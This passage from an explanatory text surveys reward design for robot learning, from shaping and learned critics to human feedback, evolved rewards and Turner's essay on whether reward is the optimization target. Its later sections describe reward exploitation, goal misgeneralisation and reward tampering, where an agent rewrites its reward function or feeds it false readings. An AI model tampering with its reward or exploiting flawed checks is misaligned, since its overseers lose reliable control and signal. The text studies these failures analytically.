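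The theorem doesn't guarantee that a potential will speed up learning. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals completed, and either can mislead a robot for a while. If a wall blocks the direct route, a distance-based potential rewards the robot for driving up to the wall and penalizes it for starting the detour. Reversing the potentials on the five-cell strip would make the robot's early estimates favour the ledge. The best policy would still be to go right, but the robot would fall more times before finding it.

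For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't fix a bad original reward. If the charger's sensor reports a successful charge whenever something blocks its light, the best policy may be to block the light, and it will still be the best policy after shaping. Later sections describe robots that exploit such errors.

### Weighted terms for walking

Designers of walking robots often intend extra rewards to change which policy is best. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained its Figure 02 humanoid in simulation. The reward included terms for matching recorded human walking, keeping to the requested speed, limiting power use and coping with pushes and uneven ground. Without the imitation term, a robot might learn to move in a way that satisfies the other terms but lacks the heel strikes and coordinated arm swings of a human gait.

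If a designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of several terms, the weights determine what the robot gives up when those terms conflict. For example, suppose a robot gets 1 per step for walking at the requested speed and 0 for standing still, and walking uses 400 watts more than standing. With a penalty of 0.002 per watt, walking is better than standing by 0.2 per step. With a penalty of 0.003, standing is better by 0.2, so a designer who wanted the robot to walk efficiently would get one that stands still.

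Figure AI simulated thousands of robots at once, each with slightly different physical properties, and collected years of experience in a few hours. At that speed, designers can try one set of reward weights, watch the result and train again. The company says the finished policy worked on real robots without further adjustment, and describes ten of them running the same network. It does not report the reward weights or any success rates, so its account is better evidence of how designers build these rewards than of how well the rewards work.

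### A learned model of progress

Handling clothes, liquids and small parts is harder to learn from scratch, and practice on a real robot is slow. Several recent systems therefore start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model first learns to imitate human demonstrations, which gives it a policy that succeeds some of the time. The robot then practises, and a reward signal improves that policy.

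The robotics company Physical Intelligence took this approach with a sparse reward that can apply to almost any task. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot −1 for every step before the last, then 0 if it succeeded or a large negative number if it failed. People watch each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. With no discounting, the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left, so the robot does best by finishing quickly.

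The large penalty for failure avoids the problem described earlier, in which a robot penalized for every step goes over the ledge to save time. On the five-cell strip, this reward function would give −2 for going from cell 2 to the charger, so the penalty for falling would have to be greater than 2.

It is hard to tell from the reward which of several thousand movements helped. To find out, Amin and colleagues trained a second network to predict the return from the camera images, scaled so that 0 means finished and −1 means very far from finished or likely to fail. This network is a critic, like the one in the 1983 pole-balancer, but it learns from the returns of whole attempts instead of from its own next prediction. Its output serves as an estimate of progress, which in their examples rises as the robot folds a garment and drops when the robot makes a mistake.

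They score each action by its *advantage*, which is the reward over the next few steps, plus the critic's new estimate, minus its old one. Suppose a task has a maximum length of 1,000 steps and the critic's estimate is −0.40, or about 400 steps left. If the estimate is −0.30 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.05, because the robot got 100 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps. If the robot instead drops something and the estimate falls to −0.45 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −0.10.

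This sum has the same form as a potential-based reward, with the critic's estimate as the potential, but Amin and colleagues use it to label recorded actions. They label an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then train the policy to imitate all the actions, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot works, the policy always receives the "positive" label. The guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply to this procedure, which depends on how accurately the critic judges progress.

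The company tested the system, called Recap, on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. For espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

Experts sometimes took over during practice and corrected the robot, and all their corrections were labelled "positive" in training. The espresso and varied-laundry results therefore don't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of extra human demonstrations. Two experiments without corrections separate them better. In the first, robots folding T-shirts and shorts increased their successes per hour by 50 per cent over two rounds of 300 attempts each. In the second, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of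 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. People still had to judge attempts and reset the scene, which limits how long such a robot can practise on its own.

### Rewards from language models

Language models can do some of this work. *Language to Rewards* (Yu et al., 2023) used one to turn a written instruction into a reward function. Two projects from September 2026 used models for the narrower task of deciding whether a real robot had succeeded.

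In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) photographed a table before and after each of the robot's attempts. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, received both photographs and the instruction, and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot practised eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. The result of one task could be the starting point for another, so people rarely had to reset the table.

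The same judgements also determined what the robot practised next. It chose tasks in proportion to their recent failure rates, with a small minimum probability for each so that it never dropped one completely. If only two tasks were possible, with recent failure rates of 10 and 60 per cent, the robot would practise the second about 86 per cent of the time.

The vision-language-action model stayed fixed during practice, and a small second network learned corrections to its movements. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. People judged these test attempts, so a lenient vision-language model couldn't have inflated the result. One six-hour run included 456 attempts, and a person had to step in 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position.

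The researchers chose their judge from five models after comparing each model's answers with human labels on 100 pairs of photographs. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, was right every time, and the others were right 95 to 98 times. A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean roughly 14 wrong rewards in a run of 456 attempts. Two photographs also can't show how the robot reached the result, so a robot that banged the mug against its stand before hanging it up would receive the same reward of 1 as a robot that hung it carefully.

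Su and colleagues used language models to write the program that supplies the reward. Their method, PARTS, resembles OBELIX's separate modules, except that the robot already has a policy for the whole task. People first watch where that policy keeps failing. For each weak point, they specify when the subtask starts, which movements the robot may adjust and what counts as success. Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) turn this description into a program that returns 1 or 0 after each attempt. People check the program's decisions against labelled examples, and the agents revise the code.

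Each subtask lasts 3 to 15 seconds, compared with 20 to 120 seconds for a full task, so the robot gets feedback more often and each piece of feedback covers fewer movements. Designers need to define success carefully because one subtask prepares for the next. A robot can pick up an earbud with a grip that makes inserting it almost impossible, and a reward for picking it up would reinforce that grip. Su and colleagues therefore defined success in the first earbud subtask as having the charging case's lid open and the case angled suitably for insertion.

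They tested PARTS in 20 full attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cable from one router to another | Program | 50% of attempts | 95% of attempts |
| Sorting ten LEGO bricks by colour | Program | 54% of bricks | 82% of bricks |
| Putting two earbuds in their case | Program, with a person checking | About 10% of attempts | About 40% of attempts |

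The cable task took 29 minutes of practice and the bricks took 17. Su and colleagues report that average success on the bricks and earbuds, which run on the same two-armed robot, rose from 32 to 61 per cent. The earbud figures in the table follow from that average and their statement that earbud success rose fourfold. They correspond to 2 successes in 20 attempts before training and 8 in 20 afterwards, a difference that could be partly luck.

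Three other learning methods had the same amount of practice time on the robot, and two of them trained only on full tasks. None clearly improved on the original policy on average. One did worse and sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which the original policy did reliably. People labelled the results for all three methods, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain why they did badly. PARTS had other advantages, because people had identified its weak points and demonstrated the difficult subtasks.

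A person had to check the program's labels for the automatic earbud rewards, because a vision-language model has trouble distinguishing a properly seated earbud from one resting on top of the case.

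## Rewards given by human teachers

When no sensor or program can distinguish good results from bad ones, a person can watch the robot and press a button to rate what it does. The designers must then decide what a press of "good" means, because the choice of algorithm depends on it. The robot could treat the press as a reward to maximise over time, a judgement of the action it has just taken, or a comparison of that action with its usual behaviour. An algorithm built for one of these meanings can fail when the person has another in mind.

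Whatever the signals mean, they can teach only a limited amount. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing argued that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the number of signals applied. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess. A yes or no can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so finding one word among 1,000 takes about ten signals, and a passage of 100 such words takes about 1,000. The limit applies only to what the teacher contributes, since a robot also learns from its own sensors. Turing concluded that teachers also need "unemotional" channels. Rewards and punishments could teach the machine to obey orders in some language, after which most of the punishments would be unnecessary.

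### Good and bad buttons

Around 2000, Juyang Weng's group at Michigan State University built SAIL, a robot that people trained partly with a "good" button and a "bad" button. Weng wanted robots to learn as children do, from people who choose what to teach only after the programming is finished. The programmers therefore couldn't write a reward function for each task, but trainers could use the same two buttons for any task. The robot's built-in value system also rewarded novelty, and trainers could guide its movements by pressing touch sensors on its body.

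People who can teach a robot only through a reward signal still try to use it to guide what the robot does next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked untrained participants to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning and, as Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added the person's signal to the reward from its environment. Participants gave more reward than punishment and changed how they taught as they came to understand the robot. They also gave rewards for actions they wanted the robot to take next, but Q-learning applies a reward to the action the robot has just taken. If someone rewards the robot to get it to pick up a bowl, the update may instead strengthen walking away from the bowl.

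### Feedback as a reward to maximise

A learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible can learn to go round in circles, like the bicycle that its designers rewarded for riding towards a goal. Suppose a teacher supplies the only reward on the five-cell strip, giving +1 for each step towards the charger and −0.5 for each step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from cell 3 to the charger has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever has a return of

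(1 − 0.9 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.81) = 2.89

The best policy is therefore never to charge. Each signal is correct for its own step, but a robot that keeps undoing its progress collects more total reward than one that charges. The teacher could prevent this by making the punishment for a backward step larger than about 0.71, but people don't normally work out such thresholds while they teach.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether people correct for this. Participants used rewards and punishments to train a virtual dog to reach a goal along a particular path. Nearly all of them rewarded the dog for walking along the path as well as for arriving. The dogs that used standard reinforcement learning turned back to earlier parts of the path to earn more reward, and they kept earning it because participants went on rewarding the same steps. Ho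 and colleagues point out that to prevent such loops in a complicated task, a teacher would have to watch every possible action at every stage and punish every way of going back.

Their other objection is that people often keep a behaviour after the praise for it stops. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shared only to get praise, she would stop once he was no longer there to praise her. Ho and colleagues argue that people keep such behaviour because they treat praise as information about which actions are valuable. The daughter may conclude that sharing leads to something else she wants, such as friends, or she may come to value sharing for itself.

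### Feedback as a judgement of the last action

Knox and Stone built their method, TAMER, on the idea that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. The learner then doesn't need to add up future rewards. It only has to predict what feedback the trainer would give for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. At every time step, the program does the following:

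1. It reads the feedback h that the trainer has given since the last step. Several presses of the same key add up.
2. If h isn't 0, it subtracts its predicted feedback for the previous action from h. The difference is the error.
3. It moves the prediction by the step size times the error.
4. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for every available action.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

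Suppose a TAMER robot starts in cell 3 with every prediction at 0 and a step size of 0.5. It moves left, the trainer gives −1, and the prediction for that move falls to −0.5. The next time it is in cell 3, moving right has the higher prediction, so it moves right. The trainer gives +1, and the prediction for moving right rises to 0.5. The robot has learned its first move without reaching the charger. The praise-collecting loop also disappears, because in cell 4 the robot compares only the feedback it expects for its next action, and the trainer prefers that it move right.

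TAMER is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the discount factor set to 0. Knox and Stone's instructions for converting an existing learner also include removing eligibility traces and random exploration. The trainer instead gets the learner to explore by punishing an action until another one looks better. This doesn't help if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

Human feedback saved a great deal of practice in two simulated tasks, but it didn't produce the best final performance. Nine people trained TAMER to play the computer game Tetris, and 19 trained it on mountain car, the valley-climbing task. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task couldn't program. After the Tetris trainers had done two practice runs, their learners averaged 66 completed lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone's own version of Sarsa reached only about 30 lines after hundreds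 of games. The best programs that searched for policies directly reached hundreds of thousands of lines but needed thousands of games. TAMER also did better early on in mountain car, but the learners with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind a well-tuned Sarsa.

TAMER's predictions can also cause praise to discourage the behavior being praised. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used many rapid rewards to teach a TurtleBot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

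Suppose, for example, that TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 2 for moving forward. If the trainer gives a single reward of 1 for staying, TAMER compares it with the predicted 4 and gets an error of −3. With a step size of 0.75, the prediction for staying falls to 1.75, below the prediction for moving forward, even though the trainer meant "yes, still good".

### Feedback as a comment on the current policy

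People don't always give the same action the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

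The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two runs it either crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. On the third run it always took the detour. The first step of that run was therefore identical for everyone, but the feedback was not:

| Dog's first two runs | Median feedback | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 24 | 9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
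| Took the best route | −18 | −10.8 |

Participants rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. They were also told at the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have made the difference larger than it would be with a robot whose ability they had to judge for themselves.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, the measure that Amin and colleagues later used to label robot actions:

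A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of what the robot currently does there. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If the robot almost always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.5, and the teacher should praise it. Once the robot almost always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.5, and the teacher should criticize it. As the robot settles on any route, that route's advantage approaches 0, so feedback should fade.

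The slider experiment fits this model only partly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about 0, but participants punished it at least as hard as the dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing the dog's detour with the best route as well as with its past behaviour.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), resembles the 1983 pole-balancer with a person in place of the critic. The pole-balancer's actor learned from the temporal-difference error, which on average equals the advantage of the action taken. If people's feedback also estimates the advantage, it can train the actor directly. After an action a in state s brings feedback f, each number θ that controls the policy changes by

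α × f × (∇π(s, a) / π(s, a))

- π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in s.
- ∇π(s, a) is how much that probability would change with a small change in θ.

Dividing by the probability corrects for the robot receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often. Suppose the policy has one preference number for each of two moves, the moves are equally likely, and the learning rate α is 0.5. One reward of 1 then raises the chance of the rewarded move from 50 to 62 per cent. With this rule, any reward for staying still, however small, makes staying still more likely.

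But the same rule can be slow to correct a habit. If the robot already chooses a move 95 per cent of the time, a punishment of −1 lowers that only to about 94.8 per cent. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predicted that these small changes would make it harder for a teacher to correct a policy, but they left the comparison for later work. The version of COACH that ran on a robot changed the preferences directly, which should reduce the problem.

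### Training a TurtleBot

That robot was a TurtleBot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. A trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give it +1, −1 or +4. With COACH, it learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each:

- going to a pink ball;
- approaching the ball from a distance but backing away when close;
- backing away from the ball when close and turning away from it when far;
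- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- going to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last of these with a method borrowed from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and gave it a reward of +4, which strengthened everything it had done on the way. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

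TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. While the trainer was teaching it about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball, so it drifted off course on the way back. It also gave the trainer no way to reward a long sequence of actions. These tests favour COACH more than an independent trial would, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used the teaching techniques COACH was designed for. The researchers also built the image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version of COACH that learned from raw images in Minecraft.

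The same researchers compared the algorithms more systematically in a simulated grid, where the learner had to reach a goal without crossing a row of bad cells. They generated the feedback by computer in three ways and ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, punishment for bad cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without eligibility traces, reasonable with them |
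| The same, plus praise for each correct action | Failed because of praise-collecting loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage over the current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH handled all three kinds, provided it used eligibility traces. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback. They proposed a version that learns in episodes and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

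### Late, mistaken and missing feedback

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and in that time the TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. The COACH algorithm applies each signal to the action from six steps earlier and uses eligibility traces to give decreasing credit to the actions before that. For signals of +1 and −1, the credit halves for about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For +4, it takes almost four minutes to halve, so the signal rewards nearly everything the robot did in a two-minute session.

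TAMER divides the credit according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each step. For mountain car, where a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives at the end of a step, the credit is:

| Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | 0% |
| 150–300 ms | 25% |
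| 300–450 ms | 37.5% |
| 450–600 ms | 37.5% |

Mistaken feedback is harder to repair because it carries less information. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) took feedback from electrodes on the scalp of a person watching a simulated wheeled robot. The brain produces a distinctive signal when someone sees a mistake, but their program detected it with only 55 to 75 per cent accuracy, depending on the person. If the errors are random, 1,000 labels carry at most as much information as about 190 perfect yes-or-no answers when accuracy is 75 per cent, and about seven when it is 55 per cent.

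Akinola and colleagues therefore used the signals only to help the robot start learning. From about 1,000 labels, a small network learned which actions the person was likely to consider correct. The robot followed this network in some early episodes and gradually stopped using it, while learning from a sparse reward for reaching the goal. The network's mistakes affected where the robot explored but not what counted as success. The researchers report that the robot learned to avoid obstacles and reach the goal, whereas a robot with only the sparse reward struggled to do either.

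Trainers also stop giving feedback. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player any further. An algorithm that treats silence as a reward of 0 would register this as a drop in reward and start to unlearn behaviour the trainer was satisfied with. TAMER and COACH both leave the policy unchanged when there is no feedback, so the behaviour stays, but they can't learn from silence that signals disapproval. SABL, another algorithm for learning from people, estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or blame, so it can treat silence as evidence of approval or disapproval.

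### Instructions as a second channel

Najar and colleagues give the robot instructions as well as rewards, much as Turing suggested, but the robot doesn't at first know what the instructions mean. A teacher might point left at several places in a maze. If turning left works out well at some of them, the robot learns that the gesture means "turn left" and can follow it at the others. Each gesture therefore helps the robot in many states, while a press of "good" applies to only one. In simulation and on a real robot, this sped up learning and meant the teacher had to give fewer signals. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, Wang (2020) likewise found that complex tasks can be hard to learn from feedback alone, and let people break them into parts using ordinary language.

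### Preference comparisons

The form of human reward that has spread most widely doesn't ask for praise or blame at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two short video clips of a learner's behaviour and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a learned reward model, a network that gives each moment of behaviour a number. If the model's rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

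exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the model gives two clips total rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learner then practises using the model's rewards. About 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same method to train language models, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips.

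Comparisons avoid several problems with buttons. Reaction time doesn't matter because people judge the clips afterwards. People also don't need a consistent scale, and praise can't fade as the learner improves, since one of the two clips is still better. The model can then score millions of steps that nobody has watched. But people can prefer behaviour that only looks right on video. In tasks that can end, it also matters that comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward, because it raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount.

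Some recent robots learn from an even simpler judgement, which is only whether an attempt succeeded. People judged 1,200 attempts this way when Amin and colleagues' 2025 robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. By Turing's argument, those verdicts carried at most 1,200 bits of information. That could be enough because the robot had already learned to fold from human demonstrations and needed the verdicts only to learn which of its attempts worked.

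## Built-in rewards and learned values

The word "values" can refer to three different things in a robot:

- the reward function, which scores what happens;
- the value estimates, which the robot learns in order to predict those scores;
- the goal that best explains what the trained robot does.

Designers choose the reward function, but the robot's value estimates and goal develop during training, and both can end up inconsistent with that function. A robot can therefore receive correct rewards throughout training and still pursue something its designers never wanted.

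### Telling the three apart

Suppose the five-cell robot practises until its estimates are accurate. Its engineers then switch learning off and swap the charger and the ledge, putting the charger in cell 1 and the ledge in cell 5. The robot's state is only a cell number, so it cannot detect the change.

| | Moving left from cell 3 | Moving right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for that step | 0 | 0 |
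| Value estimate from training | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Return after the swap, if the robot keeps going that way | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The estimates are now wrong, although the reward function is still right, since it gives +1 for the charger and −1 for a fall wherever they are. The robot turns right and falls every time, so the goal that best explains its behaviour is reaching the right-hand end of the strip. Nobody could have distinguished that goal from reaching the charger during training, because the charger was at the right-hand end.

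The value estimates aren't the robot's goal either. If engineers halved every estimate, all the predictions would be wrong, but the robot would make the same moves because it only compares estimates with each other. If learning were switched on, it would also start to correct the estimates, as it does when someone unplugs the charger.

Much of the field assumes that designers can express any goal as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls this the reward hypothesis and counts it as one of the three dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, a robot trained on a well-expressed goal may learn a different one, as the swapped strip shows.

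### Taste and sight

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues built several robots with built-in value systems. *Plasticity in Value Systems and Its Role in Adaptive Behavior* (Sporns, Almassy and Edelman, 2000) describes one kind, which picked up small blocks and used a sensor in its gripper to measure how well each block conducted electricity. Conductivity stood in for taste. A "good" taste triggered one built-in response and a "bad" taste another, and both activated a group of simulated neurons whose signal changed connections elsewhere in the network.

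The blocks also had visible patterns, which at first had no effect on the value system. After the robot had tasted enough blocks, the sight of a pattern alone could activate it, so the robot could avoid a bad block without picking it up. Evans's foraging robot learned its response to food containers in much the same way. The designers only had to specify what tasted good. But if someone repainted the blocks, the robot's learned values would be wrong until it had tasted some of them again.

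### Novelty and boredom

Huang and Weng, in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, gave the SAIL robot a built-in reward for novelty alongside its "good" and "bad" buttons. Before each action, the robot predicts what its sensors will read afterwards. Novelty is the size of its mistake:

novelty = √( average of (predicted reading − actual reading)² / σ² )

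The average runs over all the sensor readings, including every pixel of the camera image. For each reading, σ² is a running average of past squared errors, so a mistake counts for more when the robot usually predicts that reading well. The robot then adds up its three sources of reward:

total = a × punishment + b × reward + (1 − a − b) × novelty

Huang and Weng gave punishment the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because punishment usually changes an animal's behaviour faster than other kinds of feedback. If punishment has a weight of 0.5 and novelty a weight of 0.2, for example, a view with a novelty of 1 is worth 0.2. If a trainer also presses the "bad" button, which gives −1, the total falls to −0.3 and the robot learns to look elsewhere.

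Huang and Weng first tested the system in a simulation where the robot could keep looking in one direction or turn its head left or right by 30 degrees. The robot started with an estimated value of 1 for staring and 0 for turning either way. As its predictions improved, every view stopped being novel. After about 300 steps, all three estimates were near 0, and the robot moved its head at random. Psychologists call this *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps happening. When they added a toy that changed position unpredictably, the robot learned to stare at it. Huang and Weng then punished staring and rewarded turning right, and the robot soon turned right almost every time.

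The physical robot showed the same pattern. After five minutes of looking around by itself, SAIL watched a moving toy for about 20 steps while a trainer rewarded it for staying still. The experimenters then moved the toy to the left, and the robot mostly turned left. In another test, SAIL's learning rate started at 0.9 and dropped to about 0.3 once trainers began giving rewards. One uneventful step can remove nine tenths of an estimate at 0.9 but only three tenths at 0.3, so the robot remembered its trainers' rewards much longer than what had been new. These tests involved three head movements and fewer than 50 states, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how well it would work on a harder task.

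Curiosity rewards go back at least to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning could also produce curiosity and boredom. Barto makes the more general point that a learning rule works the same way whatever the source of the reward. But a robot rewarded for wrong predictions can keep earning rewards from something unpredictable. In Huang and Weng's formula, for example, the prediction errors for a flickering screen stay about as large as usual, so its novelty stays near 1 indefinitely. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in the robot's predictions, which stops when there is nothing left to learn. Qureshi and colleagues' later Pepper robot, which was rewarded for correct predictions, had the opposite problem and mostly waited.

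### Evolving the reward

Designers usually choose built-in rewards by judgement, but they can also use a search to find them. Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world of plants, predators and simple creatures, and gave each creature two networks. One network scored the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned from changes in the score, so a rise in the score acted as a reward. Offspring inherited both networks with mutations. No designer specified which situations should score highly, but creatures whose scores led them to food and away from predators had more offspring.

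Populations that combined evolution with learning were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of the two. But the experiment didn't show what makes one built-in reward better than another. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) criticised it for lacking a theoretical framework and supplied one.

Their framework separates the reward from the designer's measure of success, which they call *fitness*. A learner with a given reward function spends its lifetime in a randomly chosen environment, and the fitness function scores that lifetime. The *optimal reward function* gives the highest average fitness over many such lifetimes. Under this definition, it need not resemble the fitness function.

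In the first experiment, a learner lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these locations varied from life to life. The learner's fitness rose by 1 on every step when it wasn't hungry, and it became hungry again one step after eating. Water didn't add to fitness, but the learner couldn't eat while thirsty. After drinking, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

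Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry on nearly every step, so most of the time it receives −0.05 when it is thirsty and −0.01 when it isn't. The 0.04 difference is a penalty for thirst, although thirst isn't part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalized thirst, and fitness fell quickly when the penalty was above or below 0.04. When the penalty was too large, the learner drank enough but didn't eat enough.

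A food-only reward would eventually lead Q-learning to the right policy, but a life of 75,000 steps is too short for that. The thirst penalty gives the learner feedback sooner, like a shaping reward. Singh and colleagues compared three kinds of reward, and the worst gave a positive number for eating and 0 otherwise. They suggest it did worst because it had no negative numbers, and so did not encourage the extra exploration that small penalties do.

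The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the learner opened it, the box stayed half open for one step, and the food escaped unless the learner ate it on that step. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing on each step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps, so nothing the learner did in that time could raise its fitness.

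Out of about 54,000 reward functions, the best one for that version gave a hungry learner −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference made opening boxes worthwhile for its own sake. The learner spent the half of its life without food opening boxes, so it could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. A learner rewarded only for fitness had to discover after step 10,000 that boxes led to food.

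This suggests that designers should build in what holds in every environment and let the robot learn the rest. In the first experiment, the reward function reflected that water helps in every environment, while the value estimates reflected where the water was in a particular one. A household robot could have a built-in reward for keeping its battery charged and learn where the charger is in each home.

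The search is slow, though. Even one life for each reward function in the food and water experiment takes 243 million steps, or about nine months for a robot that takes ten steps a second, so designers would have to run it in simulation. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a faster approach that evolves reward functions instead of trying them all. The best reward function also depends on the learner and its lifespan. With unlimited time, a food-only reward would do just as well, so a reward that suits a slow learner may be unnecessary for a faster one.

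### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

A learner in Singh and colleagues' grid seeks water because of a built-in penalty. Whether a trained agent pursues the water or the reward signal itself is a separate question. An agent that pursued the signal might turn to *reward tampering*, changing the process that produces the signal instead of doing what the signal rewards. A robot could do this by rewriting its reward function or feeding it false readings.

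Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents probably won't mainly pursue reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His example is a machine that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. The argument has five main premises:

1. Reward changes an agent by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. The agent doesn't have to represent reward for this to work.
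2. While the machine is tidying, its policy is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training builds up computations about those things. Turner asks why it should come to pursue reward any more than, say, blue walls, if it happens to be working in a blue room.
3. Training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward.
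4. Proofs that a learner will find the best policy assume that it tries everything, which a real robot can't safely do.
5. A machine that cares about tidiness and understands the button would leave it alone, because pressing it would train the machine to press buttons instead of tidying.

Turner later narrowed the argument. The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew that as a general claim. In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a learned model of the world to plan ahead. COACH uses a policy-gradient rule to learn from human feedback, but Q-learning, which chooses actions by their predicted return, is not a policy-gradient method. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied to Turner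 that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

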